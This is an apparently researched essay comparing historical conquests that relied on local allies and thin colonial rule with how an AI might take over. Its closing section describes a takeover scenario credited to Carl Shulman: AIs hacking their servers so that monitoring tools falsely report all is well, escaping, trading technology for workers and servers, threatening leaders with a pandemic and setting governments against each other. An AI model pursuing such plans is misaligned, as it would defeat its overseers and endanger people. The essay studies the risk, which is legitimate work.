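Calicut is an exception, because the Portuguese had a local ally there and still failed. When Albuquerque and another Portuguese commander, Fernando Coutinho, attacked in January 1510, they had the support of Cochin, Calicut's rival and Portugal's oldest ally in India. Coutinho led his men into the palace to plunder it, and the defenders killed him and many others. Three years later a new ruler of Calicut let Albuquerque build a fort there by treaty. Albuquerque told the king of Portugal that he had urged this man to poison his predecessor. If that is true, Albuquerque gained his foothold through palace politics after an assault with an ally's support had failed.

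### Defeats with allies still in the field

In 1578 King Sebastian of Portugal invaded Morocco to restore a deposed sultan, who had a real claim to the throne but brought few soldiers. At Alcácer Quibir the reigning sultan's much larger army killed or captured nearly all of Sebastian's force of fewer than 20,000. Sebastian and both sultans died. Ixtlilxochitl was a far more useful ally to Cortés because he already had an army and territory.

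The British invaded Afghanistan in 1839 with a mostly Indian army and a deposed king, Shah Shuja, whose own troops they paid for. They put him on the throne in Kabul within months. They also paid the chiefs who controlled the mountain passes to be their allies, which worked well enough until 1841, when the British cut the payments to save money. The chiefs closed the passes, and the people of Kabul revolted soon afterwards. In January 1842 about 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 camp followers left the city for Jalalabad, and hardly any arrived. The British sent another army that autumn, burned Kabul's great bazaar and went home.

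In Chile, Pedro de Valdivia arrived in 1540 with about 150 Spaniards and many more Andean auxiliaries. The Mapuche killed him in 1553. Their leader in that war, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's groom and knew how Spanish cavalry fought. The Spaniards later also recruited Mapuche auxiliaries, but still lost every town south of the Biobío river around 1600. In 1641 they agreed to treat the river as a frontier.

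Coronado's expedition of 1540 was another failure with allies, but few of them were local. *Handbook 144*, a guide to the early Spanish expeditions, puts his force at 300 soldiers and several hundred Indian allies when he set out from western Mexico. Those allies came from Mexico, and he found few more among the Pueblo towns he invaded in what is now New Mexico. He defeated the towns and went on as far as Kansas, but like de Soto he found little he wanted to conquer, and he came home in 1542 without gold.

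### Victories with hardly any local help

Cajamarca is the most famous victory of this kind, but Pizarro found allies soon afterwards. Albuquerque won a smaller victory at Hormuz, an island at the mouth of the Persian Gulf. In 1507, with fewer than 500 men, he destroyed its fleet and made its young king promise tribute. Then several of his captains deserted with their ships, and he had to leave. He took Hormuz for good in 1515 with a much larger force that included Indian troops.

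The Dutch conquest of the Banda Islands lasted, though the Dutch had hardly any Bandanese on their side. In 1621 Jan Pieterszoon Coen, governor-general of the Dutch East India Company, attacked these small islands in eastern Indonesia, then the world's only source of nutmeg. He had fewer than 2,000 European soldiers and some Japanese mercenaries and Javanese rowers. His men killed, starved or deported most of a population that historians usually put at around 15,000, and the Company brought in enslaved people to work the nutmeg groves.

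Coen could do without Bandanese allies because he faced only 15,000 people and did not mean to govern the survivors. Cortés needed the people of Mexico for tribute and labour. An AI that could replace human labour with machines would be closer to Coen's position, though it would face far more people.

### The cases side by side

| Invasion | Local forces | Opponent's unity | Disease | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
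| Albuquerque, Hormuz, 1507 | Almost none | Young king, strong minister | Little part | Won tribute, then left |
| Albuquerque, Calicut, 1510 | Support from Cochin | United | Little part | Failed |
| Albuquerque, Goa, 1510 | Timoja's men | Divided | Little part | Won, lost, won again |
| Albuquerque, Malacca, 1511 | Help from merchants | Divided | Little part | Won |
| Albuquerque, Aden, 1513 | None from the area | United | Little part | Failed |
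| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | Tens of thousands | Divided | Smallpox on both sides | Won |
| Ayllón, Atlantic coast, 1526 | None that lasted | Many small peoples | Hurt invaders | Failed |
| Montejo, Yucatán, 1527–35 | Few | Many small states | Hurt invaders | Failed twice |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | A few guides, mostly captives | Rival chiefdoms | Hurt invaders | Destroyed |
| Pizarro, Peru, 1532–37 | Thousands, after Cajamarca | Civil war | May have killed the emperor | Won |
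| Montejo's son, Yucatán, 1537–46 | Some Maya states | Many small states | Had weakened the Maya | Won most of it |
| De Soto, Southeast, 1539–43 | Brief help from several chiefs | Rival chiefdoms | Small part | Failed |
| Coronado, Southwest, 1540–42 | Few, besides allies from Mexico | Separate towns | Little part | Failed |
| Spain, southern Chile, 1550–1641 | Andean and Mapuche auxiliaries | No central ruler | Killed many Mapuche | Failed |
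| Portugal, Morocco, 1578 | Deposed sultan, few men | Divided | Little part | Destroyed |
| Dutch, Banda, 1621 | Almost none | Separate villages | Little part | Won |
| Portugal, Kandy, 1630 | Thousands, many of whom changed sides | United | Little part | Destroyed |
| East India Company, Mughal Empire, 1686–90 | Few | United in Bengal | Hurt invaders | Failed |
| East India Company, Bengal, 1757–65 | Sepoys, bankers, Mir Jafar | Divided | Hurt invaders | Won |
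| France, Saint-Domingue, 1802–03 | Black generals, who changed sides | Divided, then united | Ruined the French army | Failed |
| Britain, Kandy, 1803 | A claimant with few followers | United | Hurt invaders | Failed |
| Britain, Kandy, 1815 | Leading chiefs | Divided | Little part | Won |
| Britain, Afghanistan, 1839–42 | Shah Shuja's troops, paid chiefs | Divided, then rose together | Little part | Failed |
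| Italy, Ethiopia, 1895–96 | Eritreans stayed, Tigrayan lords left | United by 1896 | Cattle plague had earlier caused famine | Failed |

In eleven of these cases the invader had substantial local help for most of the war, and it won seven of them, failing in Calicut, Chile, Morocco and Afghanistan. In the other thirteen it won only at Hormuz and Banda. Some of these judgements are debatable. If de Soto and the Italians were counted as having help, invaders with help would have won seven of thirteen cases, and those without it two of eleven. Invaders with help would still have won more often, but a few more disputed cases could weaken the pattern a good deal.

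These numbers are not the odds of winning with or without allies, because the cases are not a random sample, and Albuquerque and Kandy together account for eight of the 24. Sebastian and Leclerc also lost with armies far larger than Pizarro's. Local people may also join an invader because he looks likely to win, in which case their help is partly a result of his success.

The column on unity is the least reliable, because a country that drives out an invader tends to look united afterwards. In 1894, Ethiopia looked divided enough that Italy based a policy on those divisions.

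Disease badly hurt the invaders in six of the fifteen failures, and in all six they had no lasting local help. Hungry men camped on a swampy island fall ill more easily than men fed by a friendly city, so the table can't show whether disease or the lack of allies caused these failures.

No systematic dataset seems to settle whether these invasions failed for lack of allies. The Correlates of War project, a standard academic database, lists wars between states and peoples outside the state system, but it begins in 1816, leaves out small wars, and does not record how many of the invader's soldiers were local. Failures are also harder to find than successes. If the last four survivors of Narváez's expedition had died on the way home, historians would know far less about why it failed.

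A fairer sample would start with the licences the Spanish crown issued before expeditions sailed, because they cover expeditions that failed as well as those that succeeded. It would include Montejo, Narváez and Pizarro. Cortés would have to be added separately, because he began his conquest without a licence.

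## How few officials and troops held colonies

Conquering central Mexico took far more people than holding it afterwards. In the summer of 1521, about 1,000 Spaniards and roughly 100,000 local fighters were attacking Tenochtitlan. If smallpox had left 2 to 4 million people in central Mexico, that was 25 to 50 fighters per thousand inhabitants. Afterwards most of the allies went home, and there was less than one Spaniard for every two thousand people. More Spaniards kept arriving, but historians have no count of them as good as the staff lists that later empires published.

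### The thin white line in Africa

In his 1980 article "The Thin White Line", Anthony Kirk-Greene, a historian and former district officer in Nigeria, counted the men who ran Britain's African colonies. Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'*, extended the count to 33 British, French and Belgian colonies, which had barely 3,000 European administrators for nearly 90 million Africans around 1937. He counted only officials who governed provinces and districts, not doctors, engineers, police or central office staff in the capitals.

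| Colony, about 1937 | European administrators | Africans per administrator |
|---|---|---|
| French Congo | 66 | 5,800 |
| Northern Rhodesia (Zambia) | 109 | 12,600 |
| Belgian Congo | 728 | 15,100 |
| Kenya | 164 | 18,700 |
| Gold Coast (Ghana) | 91 | 39,200 |
| Nigeria | 353 | 56,400 |
| Average of all 33 colonies | | 27,900 |

These figures are rough. Scholars, including Kirk-Greene, had long put the Belgian Congo's ratio at 35,000 Africans per administrator, but that left out 412 European "agents" who took censuses and ran public works. Counting them cuts the ratio by more than half. The population figures are also uncertain, because few colonies had held a proper census.

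In 1937 the government of Nigeria employed about 2,000 Europeans in all roles, or 0.1 per thousand inhabitants. Adding its 2,324 police, nearly all of them African, brings the ratio to 0.2. A full count would also include African soldiers, clerks and chiefs, and the northern emirs' police, but Richens does not give their numbers.

### British India in 1901, counted two ways

British India has better figures. The Imperial Gazetteer of India (1909), an official handbook, estimated that about 1,200 Englishmen governed 230 million people there and partly controlled 60 million more in the princely states. This is the source of the familiar picture of a thousand men ruling 300 million. According to History Today's *Administering India*, the Indian Civil Service, the elite corps that held most of the top posts, never had more than 1,200 members, and a huge staff of clerks and provincial officials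 worked beneath it.

The army then had roughly 75,000 British and 150,000 Indian soldiers, a ratio the British had adopted after 1857. The table starts with the British and then adds Indians group by group.

| Group | Number | Running total per thousand inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| British civil officials | 1,200 | 0.005 |
| British soldiers | 75,000 | 0.33 |
| Indian soldiers | 150,000 | 0.98 |
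| Police, nearly all Indian | 145,000 | 1.6 |
| Indians in senior executive and judicial posts | 3,600 | 1.6 |
| Village watchmen | 700,000 | 4.7 |

Counting Indians raises the ratio fourteenfold, from 0.33 to 4.7 per thousand inhabitants. The higher figure still omits the clerks and the village headmen, who were the closest equivalent to salaried chiefs in most of British India. Including them would raise the ratio to just under 7 if there were half a million, which is a guess.

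The watchmen's job, though, was to tell the police about strangers and about known criminals who went out on dark nights, so they were hardly a security force. Without them, the ratio is 1.6.

### The rule of twenty per thousand

Military planners often use a rule of thumb that stabilising a hostile population takes about 20 security personnel per thousand inhabitants. The rule comes from *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995). Quinlivan, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, reasoned that an occupier has to protect and watch the whole population, so the force it needs depends on the number of inhabitants, not guerrillas. He counted soldiers and police together, foreign and local.

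In his examples, the United States had about 2.3 police officers per thousand people, and the American constabulary in occupied Germany had about the same. India used 5.7 per thousand against Sikh militants in the Punjab in the early 1990s. Britain used about 20 per thousand in Northern Ireland, and about the same against a communist insurgency in Malaya in 1952.

British India would have needed 4.6 million security personnel to reach 20 per thousand people. The British alone amounted to less than 2 percent of that number, and adding every Indian in the table brings the total to 23 percent, so local people close only about a fifth of the gap. The 23 percent includes the watchmen, who resemble the 210,000 part-time Home Guards that Quinlivan left out of his ratio for Malaya. Without the watchmen, India had 8 percent of the required number.

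Most of the force in Malaya was also local. Police and special constables, most of them recruited in Malaya, made up 71,000 of the 111,000 people Quinlivan counted. Britain and the Commonwealth supplied fewer than 40,000 troops, or about 7 per thousand inhabitants.

Quinlivan did not claim that 20 was a threshold. He called his cases suggestive and warned that large forces do not guarantee success. Later writers turned his highest figures into a requirement. A 2006 US field manual on counterinsurgency gave its own troops-per-thousand guidance, according to IDA, an American defence research institute.

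The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, disputes the reasoning behind the rule. It analyzed 83 conflicts since the Second World War and found that outcomes closely tracked the number of government troops per insurgent. Governments that outnumbered insurgents by more than ten to one nearly always won, though some won with much lower ratios. Quinlivan had rejected this kind of ratio, quoting a British officer's view that it was a dangerous illusion. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* makes a different criticism, that the force needed depends on the strategy, and that protecting a population takes more troops than hunting insurgents.

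The Dupuy finding fits the colonies better. India in 1901 had very few insurgents, so a small army was enough. On Quinlivan's approach, the right comparison for a country mostly at peace is an ordinary police force. India had 0.6 regular police per thousand people, about a quarter of the American level.

### Why so few were enough

Colonial governments left most administration to the people already doing it. Hubert Lyautey, a French officer, wrote in 1902 that the conqueror should leave traditional chiefs in charge of police, justice and tax collection as far as possible. As in Mexico and Bengal, local rulers already knew which villages owed what, so the conqueror needed far fewer assessors.

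Kirk-Greene thought the thin white line depended on "coercion, collaborators, confidence, and competence", and he stressed the last two. Richens follows Robinson in thinking the collaborators mattered most. He also finds that colonies with better-paid governors had fewer administrators. This might mean that abler officials could manage in smaller numbers, but a governor's salary is a very indirect measure of his district officers' ability.

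Colonial governments also wanted fairly little. They expected each colony to pay for itself, so in the depression of the 1930s Nigeria and Kenya cut their administrators by about 15 percent. Richens finds that revenue alone explains only about a fifth of the variation between colonies in the number of administrators. Adding the number of European settlers, the share of Africans working for wages and a measure of foreign profits raises this to about 70 percent. Where Europeans wanted African land or labour, they used more officials. Governments also hired more after the Second World War, when they began to promise development. Nigeria had 372 administrators in 1938 and 531 in 1955.

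Colonial governments partly made up for having few officials by using violence. In 1905, people in the south of German East Africa, now Tanzania, rebelled against orders to grow cotton for export. Germany had only a few hundred of its own soldiers there, so it relied on African troops and destroyed crops and villages. Historians estimate that 75,000 to 300,000 people died, most of them in the famine that followed.

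In April 1919 the British general Reginald Dyer ordered fifty Indian and Gurkha riflemen to fire on an unarmed crowd at Amritsar, in the Punjab. They killed at least 379 people in about ten minutes. Dyer told an official inquiry that he had wanted to make an impression on the whole province.

The shooting did frighten people, but it also lost the British much of the Indian cooperation they depended on. Mohandas Gandhi, who had recruited soldiers for Britain in 1918, launched a campaign in 1920 that asked Indians to leave government schools, courts and offices. Many did, though far too few to stop the government working. He called the campaign off in 1922 after a crowd burned a police station with the policemen inside.

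A colonial army could also concentrate its troops in one area. At 20 soldiers per thousand inhabitants, the 225,000 troops in India could have controlled about 11 million people at once, or 5 percent of the population. If revolts stayed smaller than that, the British could send troops by rail to one district after another. In a larger revolt they would have needed help from Britain, as they did in 1857. The prospect of that help probably deterred some people from rebelling, since beating the local garrison would not have ended the war.

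Killingray, reviewing one of Kirk-Greene's books, judged that the thin white line could usually keep control without much anxiety, despite occasional serious disorder. That is fair for most years, but the system had rarely faced trouble in many places at once.

### What thin rule could not do

Colonial officials were much better at preventing a general revolt than at getting detailed orders carried out. Times Higher Education's *Masters of all they surveyed?*, another review of Kirk-Greene's work, describes colonial rule as minimal government. It was often arbitrary and brutal, but it could do little beyond keeping order and was not good even at exploiting the colonies' resources.

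The police in India show how little the British could supervise. The *Imperial Gazetteer* reports that the police were often incompetent or dishonest, that extortion and the mistreatment of prisoners persisted, and that murder and robbery had recently been increasing. The government published the *Gazetteer* and had good reason to praise the system, so this is good evidence.

In Africa officials often had to accept practices they disliked. The French tolerated slavery, and even some slave trading, after they conquered their West African colonies, because they needed the support of the local elites who owned the slaves. The British had little success introducing individual rights to buy and sell land. Once they had agreed to respect custom, anyone who wanted land could claim that custom was on his side, and one official in the Gold Coast complained that manufacturing ancient traditions had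 become "a rural industry". The British had backed the chiefs' authority because it was useful, but in the 1930s chiefs in the Gold Coast used it to organise cocoa farmers to withhold their crop from European buyers, including British companies.

Indirect rule was hardest where there were no strong rulers to work through. Northern Nigeria had Muslim emirs with their own courts and tax collectors, and the number of Africans per administrator there stayed at about 64,000 between 1912 and 1938. In the south, where authority was more dispersed, the number fell from about 60,000 to 45,000. The south also had more money, from cocoa, but some of it went north, so Richens thinks the emirs supplied authority that the southern chiefs could not. Across all 33 colonies, however, he finds no clear link between how centralised a society had been and how many officials the Europeans sent.

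In south-eastern Nigeria, the British appointed chiefs in many communities that had never had them. In 1929 a rumour spread that these men were about to help tax women. Thousands of women attacked the chiefs' houses and courts, and soldiers and police shot more than fifty of them dead. The British then dropped the appointed chiefs and tried to find out how the communities had governed themselves before.

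Part of the reason for such mistakes was that European officials were too expensive to station in every village. An AI that could run many copies of itself might not have this problem, and could supervise people far more closely than a district officer responsible for 56,000. But it would still need people to obey the copies, and a shortage of officials was not why the women of south-eastern Nigeria rebelled.

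### Does conquered territory pay?

In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one reader suggested that a newly conquered region at best breaks even for about a generation, because the conqueror has to leave troops there. The reader also doubted that the conqueror could turn the conquered people into soldiers. If the reader is right, one conquest would not make the next easier, as Kokotajlo's model requires it to. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had used conquered people as soldiers, sending native armies on new expeditions soon after Tenochtitlan fell.

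The same reader then argued, more convincingly, that control through local elites is so imprecise that the conqueror gets little from it. The conquered state already spends most of what it collects, and the conqueror cannot easily make it do anything new. He would also have to pay to fight rebels, since native revolts in Mexico continued until 1933, according to another reader.

Kokotajlo replied that Spain had taken enormous wealth out of the Americas within a generation, while the Spanish government spent very little there. So much treasure reached Europe that it helped push up prices. He added that if ruling territory usually cost more than it brought in, large empires would never have formed.

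The history mostly supports the reply, although the wealth came more slowly than it suggests. Apart from early plunder such as Atahualpa's gold, most of the wealth was silver from mines the Spaniards began working in the mid-1540s, more than twenty years after Tenochtitlan fell. The British charged India for its own government, including the salary of the minister in London who oversaw it. African colonies covered most of their own costs, but many brought in little beyond that.

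Imprecise control was enough to supply labour to the silver mines at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia. In the 1570s Francisco de Toledo, the viceroy who had taken Vilcabamba, ordered highland provinces to send about 13,500 men a year to work there. The kurakas had to find the men, much as their predecessors had found labourers for the Incas. Toledo could count the men when they arrived, so he didn't need to control what happened inside each village. A conqueror can get silver, grain or labourers through local lords who ignore most of his other orders, but he would need much closer control to get something complicated, such as computer chips made to an exact design.

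The labour draft also exhausted the communities that supplied its workers. Many men left their villages to escape it, and kurakas who could not fill their quotas had to pay for substitutes.

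## What happened to the allies after victory

Toledo's labour drafts also took men from peoples who had helped the Spaniards. The Huanca, whose lords had fed Pizarro's army in 1533, had to send workers to the mercury mine at Huancavelica. Many allies in Mexico, Peru and India got less than the invaders had promised them, but they might have done worse if they had refused to join. A fairer way to judge an ally's choice is to compare the ally with neighbours who resisted or stayed out of the war, and then to consider what it could have known when it chose.

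### Tlaxcala's privileges

Tlaxcala had to ask for its rewards, which are the best known. In 1534 its governor, Diego Maxixcatzin, led an embassy to Spain. *Origen y significado del escudo de Tlaxcala* (Herrera Valdez, 2015) explains that the Spaniards had just founded the city of Puebla nearby, and Tlaxcala's nobles feared that settlers would interfere in their government. Charles V gave Tlaxcala the title of loyal city and a coat of arms. He also promised that the crown would never give the province away, which protected it from becoming an encomienda, a grant that let a private Spaniard collect a community's tribute and labour. Tlaxcala's council of nobles answered only to the king and his viceroy.

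Gibson argues in *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI* that historians have exaggerated the value of these privileges. Many were purely honorary. The Tlaxcalans had exemptions from tribute and from labour outside the province, but they paid tribute every year from 1521 and worked on Puebla's cathedral. Their lords never got the three towns they had demanded from Cortés in 1520.

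*La República de Tlaxcala ante el rey de España* (Díaz Serrano 2012) describes a violent campaign against the old religion in Tlaxcala after 1527, when a new head took over the Franciscan convent there. Several native priests and lords died, including some who had fought beside the Spaniards a few years earlier.

Gibson thinks Tlaxcala did best around 1550. Its population was still large, few Spaniards lived there, and the nobles ran their own affairs so well that they sometimes seem to have exploited the Spaniards. He means only the nobles, since commoners had to pay both them and the king. By 1600 there were more Spaniards and far fewer Tlaxcalans. Spanish cattle trampled the fields, and officials granted land to Spaniards despite royal orders. The commoners could no longer pay the nobles, and the nobles could no longer pay the crown.

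Tlaxcala itself gained almost nothing from its most famous service to the crown after the conquest. In 1591 it sent 400 families to settle in the north, where the Spaniards had spent about forty years fighting nomadic peoples they called Chichimecas. Martínez Baracs (1993) describes the bargaining, which won the settlers land apart from the Spaniards, freedom from tribute, food for two years and tax-free markets for thirty years. One colony, beside Saltillo, stayed independent of the Spanish town's magistrate.

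The people who remained in Tlaxcala got a reduction of 25 men in the labour draft for Puebla's cathedral. The following year the same viceroy tricked them into accepting a new tax. When they resisted, officials jailed the whole council in 1599 and seized the city's property.

In 1591 the Tlaxcalans asked for a written copy of the liberties that Cortés had promised their ancestors. Seventy years after the fall of Tenochtitlan, they evidently still had no document that settled what he had agreed to.

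Other historians are more positive about the alliance's results. Díaz Serrano (2005), in *De valerosos guerreros a notables súbditos*, calls Tlaxcala one of the monarchy's most privileged cities and credits this to its skill in negotiation. R. Jovita Baber argues that Tlaxcalans helped to shape colonial law by using it. *Indian Lords, Hispanic Gentlemen* follows the Salazars, a noble family who still held political office as Tlaxcalan aristocrats in the late eighteenth century. The present state of Tlaxcala has borders close to those of 1519, which Rendón Garcini, in *Breve historia de Tlaxcala*, attributes to centuries of defending its sovereignty. The two views are compatible, because the province kept its identity and its leading families while most of its people paid much the same as their neighbours.

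### Were the Mexica worse off?

In fighting Cortés, the Mexica lost their capital, their empire and probably most of the people in the city during the siege. But the difference between them and his allies soon shrank. Gibson notes that the defeated Mexica became Spain's allies in later wars, much as the Tlaxcalans had after their own battles with Cortés. Mexica warriors took part in the invasion of Guatemala, and Cossich Vielman (2021) lists quarters named after both Tenochtitlan and Tlaxcala in the colony where many of the invaders settled.

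The results of neutrality are harder to judge. The Purépecha, whose kingdom lay west of the Aztec Empire, refused to help the Mexica in 1520 and took no part in the siege. They submitted to Cortés in 1522 without a major war. In 1530 Nuño de Guzmán, then the most powerful Spanish official in Mexico, tortured and killed their king.

Guzmán was on his way to conquer the north-west with native soldiers, including 1,200 men from Tlaxcala. His interpreter, whom Martínez Baracs quotes, reported that no more than twenty of the Tlaxcalans survived and that Guzmán left nearly all of those in chains. Guzmán killed a neutral king and enslaved allied soldiers within about a year, so neither neutrality nor alliance gave much protection against an official whom nobody restrained.

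### Huejotzingo and the settlers in Guatemala

Huejotzingo, a city south of Tlaxcala, also sided with Cortés. It first became part of his estates. When colonial administrators overtaxed the city in 1529 and 1530, while Cortés was away, its people joined his lawsuit against them. World History Commons reports that in 1538 the king ordered the return of two thirds of the tribute.

They were less successful without Cortés, who died in 1547. In 1560 royal officials raised Huejotzingo's tribute from about 2,000 pesos to 14,800, besides maize. In its unsuccessful appeal, the *Letter to the King of Spain*, the Council of Huejotzingo wrote that the city had fed and clothed the Spaniards, carried their wounded, provided wood and pitch for the brigantines and sent men on campaigns as far as Guatemala. The council added that Cortés had often promised to speak to the king for them, "but perhaps before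 you he forgot us".

The council also told the king that the Spaniards had hanged several Tlaxcalan nobles for fighting badly, and that many Tlaxcalans had run away. It claimed that Huejotzingo's ancestors had never paid tribute to anyone, which is doubtful because the Mexica had dominated the city in the fifteenth century. The allies were competing for the king's favour, so each gained by belittling the others.

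The letter is good evidence that the tribute had risen, but weak evidence that allies did worse than others, because many native towns wrote to the king in these years. Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* reports that in 1570 the native leaders of Mexico City and Texcoco agreed to send a joint complaint about their treatment. Texcoco had been Cortés's most important ally in the siege of the enemy capital that became Mexico City.

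Nahua soldiers helped the Spanish conquer the Maya in Guatemala. In 1539 the crown exempted these soldiers from tribute and labour, but local officials ignored the order. When a governor tried to tax the Nahua like the Maya, the leaders of Ciudad Vieja sued. Matthew reports that they were refused in 1571 and petitioned again in 1573. The questions in the second petition are longer and more anxious, and she finds a sense of betrayal in them. The petitioners insisted that they were nobles, Christians and the equals of the Spanish conquerors. The first petition had come to include the Maya who had fought on the Spanish side, but in the second the petitioners no longer spoke for them.

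The allies' descendants in Ciudad Vieja won a partial exemption from tribute in 1622, about a century after the invasion. According to a review of Matthew's book *Memories of Conquest*, those who could prove their descent then paid only a fraction of what others paid. The allies had done fairly well compared with the conquered Maya, but badly compared with the Spaniards they had marched beside, many of whom lived on Maya tribute.

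### The Huanca and the Cañari

The Huanca lords compiled a bill from their khipus. It listed llamas, maize, cloth, sandals, firewood and carriers, as well as the number of people who had not come back, and it separated what the lords had given from what the Spaniards had looted. Felipe Guacrapáucar, a lord's son, took the family's case to Spain in the early 1560s and returned with a coat of arms. The crown does not seem to have paid the bill.

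Some Huanca may have regretted the alliance by 1565, when Spanish officials found a store of pikes in their valley and suspected a planned revolt. But resisting the Spaniards in the 1530s would have meant fighting for the Incas, whom the Huanca wanted to escape. Staying neutral might not have been safe either. Manco would probably have demanded their help, and his son Titu Cusi described him attacking the Huanca and destroying their main shrine because they had helped the Spaniards.

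The Cañari in Cuzco got a more useful reward. They paid no tribute and did not have to work in the mines. In return they guarded the city, carried official messages and served as executioners, and a Cañari beheaded Túpac Amaru in 1572. But the Cañari in their homeland, hundreds of miles to the north, paid tribute and dug for gold. The Spaniards also exempted the Inca nobles of Cuzco, so the Cañari there had much the same tax status as the royal family they had helped to overthrow.

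### Awadh and Hyderabad

India is the best place to test whether allies benefited from loyalty, because dozens of states dealt with the East India Company for several generations. Awadh's nawabs became allies of the Company in 1765, after it defeated them at Buxar. They lent it millions of rupees for its wars against Nepal and Burma. In 1856 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, annexed Awadh on the grounds that its king, Wajid Ali Shah, governed badly. The king disarmed his troops instead of resisting. His mother travelled to London to appeal, without success.

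Hyderabad, an equally close ally, kept its throne until the Indian army invaded in 1948. The table compares the two with some of their neighbours.

| State | Dealings with the Company | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Awadh | Ally from 1765 | Annexed in 1856 |
| Hyderabad | Lasting ally from 1798 | Survived until 1948 |
| Mysore | Four wars, then a new ruler under British supervision | Survived until 1947 |
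| Gwalior, Sindia's state | Wars in 1803 and 1843 | Survived until 1948 |
| Indore, Holkar's state | Wars in 1804–05 and 1817 | Survived until 1948 |
| Poona, the peshwa's state | Ally from 1802, war in 1817 | Annexed in 1818 |
| Punjab | Treaty of friendship in 1809, wars from 1845 | Annexed in 1849 |

Mysore, Gwalior and Indore fought the Company and still outlasted Awadh, though Tipu Sultan's own family lost Mysore. The table has too few cases to show that fighting was wise, but it suggests that surviving until 1858 mattered most. That year the British promised the princes to annex no more territory, and they almost entirely kept the promise until they left India.

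The rebellion of 1857 gave the British a good reason to stop annexing their allies. Many of the sepoys who rebelled came from Awadh, and its annexation had angered them. Hyderabad and most other large states had stayed loyal, and the governor-general, Lord Canning, called the princes "breakwaters" against the storm. These other princes were the main beneficiaries of the fall of Awadh's kings, who had kept all their agreements with the British for ninety years.

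### Joining when you expect betrayal

A people can sensibly join an invader that it fully expects to break its word, so an invader's commitment problem doesn't show that its allies naively believed its promises.

Suppose two neighbouring peoples each value their present position at 60, and an invader promises 100 to any people that joins it. If both refuse, the invader fails and each stays at 60. If only one joins, the invader wins, and the people that refused is conquered and left with 10. The invader then cuts its ally's reward to 70, but no further, because it needs that ally to hold the country. If both join, the invader can use either against the other, so it cuts both rewards to 40. The table shows the result for one of the two peoples.

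| | Neighbour joins | Neighbour refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 40 | 70 |
| Refuse | 10 | 60 |

Each people does better by joining, whatever the other does, so both join and each gets 40, although each would have had 60 if both had refused. These rewards already account for the invader breaking its promise, so neither people was fooled. In Oak and Swamy's account of India, by contrast, rulers joined the Company because they found its promises fairly believable.

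The result does not depend on a lone ally doing well. Suppose the invader cuts a lone ally's reward to 50, so that each people would prefer to refuse if it were sure the other would refuse too. Joining is still better if the chance that the neighbour joins is above 25 percent, so moderate distrust between neighbours is enough to make both join.

Tlaxcala faced a choice like this after the Spaniards' retreat in 1520, when the Mexica offered it peace. Mexico News Daily says that accepting would have been the end of Cortés, but that the Tlaxcalans hated the Mexica and probably did not trust their word. They also had to consider what Huejotzingo or Texcoco might do. If Tlaxcala had abandoned Cortés, it might later have faced more Spaniards with other allies.

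The example treats each people as one decision-maker, but in practice a few lords chose, and they fared better from the choice than the commoners did. Around 1550, a noble in Tlaxcala's government could reasonably have thought his father had chosen well, while a farmer who paid tribute to both that noble and the Spanish king might have disagreed.

### What the allies could have known

One reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that local people joined the conquistadors because they did not see such a small group as a long-term threat. Kokotajlo questioned this, asking why the Tlaxcalans didn't expect to be conquered next, since Spaniards fearsome enough to be good allies should also have been frightening as future enemies.

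Winning battles and holding a country take different strengths. A few hundred Spaniards could break an enemy line, but they could not occupy a province of many thousands of people. After the retreat of 1520, Tlaxcala's rulers were strong enough to set the terms of the alliance. If the Spaniards did take control, local lords had reason to expect them to rule indirectly, as the Mexica had.

The allies were right that the Spaniards were few, but only for about a generation. Then more ships came and epidemics killed most of the native population, so the balance of numbers that had protected Tlaxcala in 1550 was gone by 1600. Nobody in 1519 could have foreseen the epidemics, but the arrival of more Spaniards was easier to predict, since Narváez landed with a larger force than Cortés's the following spring.

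The harm to the allies' religion was the easiest to foresee. Cortés destroyed the images in Cempoala's temple before he marched inland, and in 1519 he asked Tlaxcala's lords to give up their gods too. They refused, and he dropped the matter while he needed them. The killings of the late 1520s came after Tenochtitlan had fallen and he no longer needed their help.

The invaders' reputation for violence probably won them allies. In the example, a conquered people gets less than 10 if the invader is more brutal, which makes refusing to join worse without making joining less attractive. After the massacre at Cholula, other towns knew what could happen to them if they opposed Cortés.

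A reputation for betraying allies deterred new allies less than it should have, because news of betrayal often came too late or did not spread. Guzmán put his Tlaxcalan soldiers in chains about ten years after the siege, and the Huanca in 1533 had almost certainly never heard of Tlaxcala. Matthew concludes that the leaders of Ciudad Vieja were not necessarily traitors or naive, because they understood the invasions through their own long experience of alliance and conquest.

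In India the news did travel, and by 1798 the Nizam of Hyderabad could have known how the Company had treated Mir Jafar. But he still feared the Marathas after his defeat at Kharda, and he signed a treaty with the Company anyway.

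## Whether an AI could recruit human allies in the same way

Many governments today fear their neighbours, as the Nizam feared the Marathas, so an AI that wanted allies might find them easily. But an AI would differ from Cortés and the Company in several ways, some of which would make allies harder to get and some of which would make them less necessary.

### What an AI could offer a government

In the 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Shulman how an AI takeover might happen. Shulman began with AI systems that want to take over and manage to hack the computers they run on. The tools people use to monitor and retrain those systems run on the same computers, so the people in charge might keep getting reports that all is well. If those people then built automated factories and armies, the AIs would need no allies and could wait until the armies stopped taking human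 orders.

Allies matter if the AIs act before those machines exist. Shulman suggested that an escaped AI could approach governments that had fallen behind in AI, such as North Korea, or perhaps China or Russia. It would offer technology that would let the country catch up, in exchange for workers and server farms. The government could check some of the goods at once, so it wouldn't have to take the whole bargain on trust, and it would know that another government might accept if it refused. Shulman thought an AI might also threaten countries and individual leaders, for example with a pandemic, and that this could deter them from destroying its data centres.

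A government that expected its rival to accept would be in much the same position as either of two neighbouring peoples who both join an invader they expect to betray them. Shulman compared this to Cortés's allies in Mexico, and thought human factions, each looking after itself, could do "much of the work of subjugating humanity". If so, an AI's need for allies would not protect humanity, since Cortés also needed allies and found them.

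In a later podcast, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*, Patel also cited the East India Company, saying his main worry was AIs playing people off against each other as the Company had done in India. He then described a couple of hundred conquistadors taking over an empire of 10 million, but left out the local armies, which are the best reason to make the comparison.

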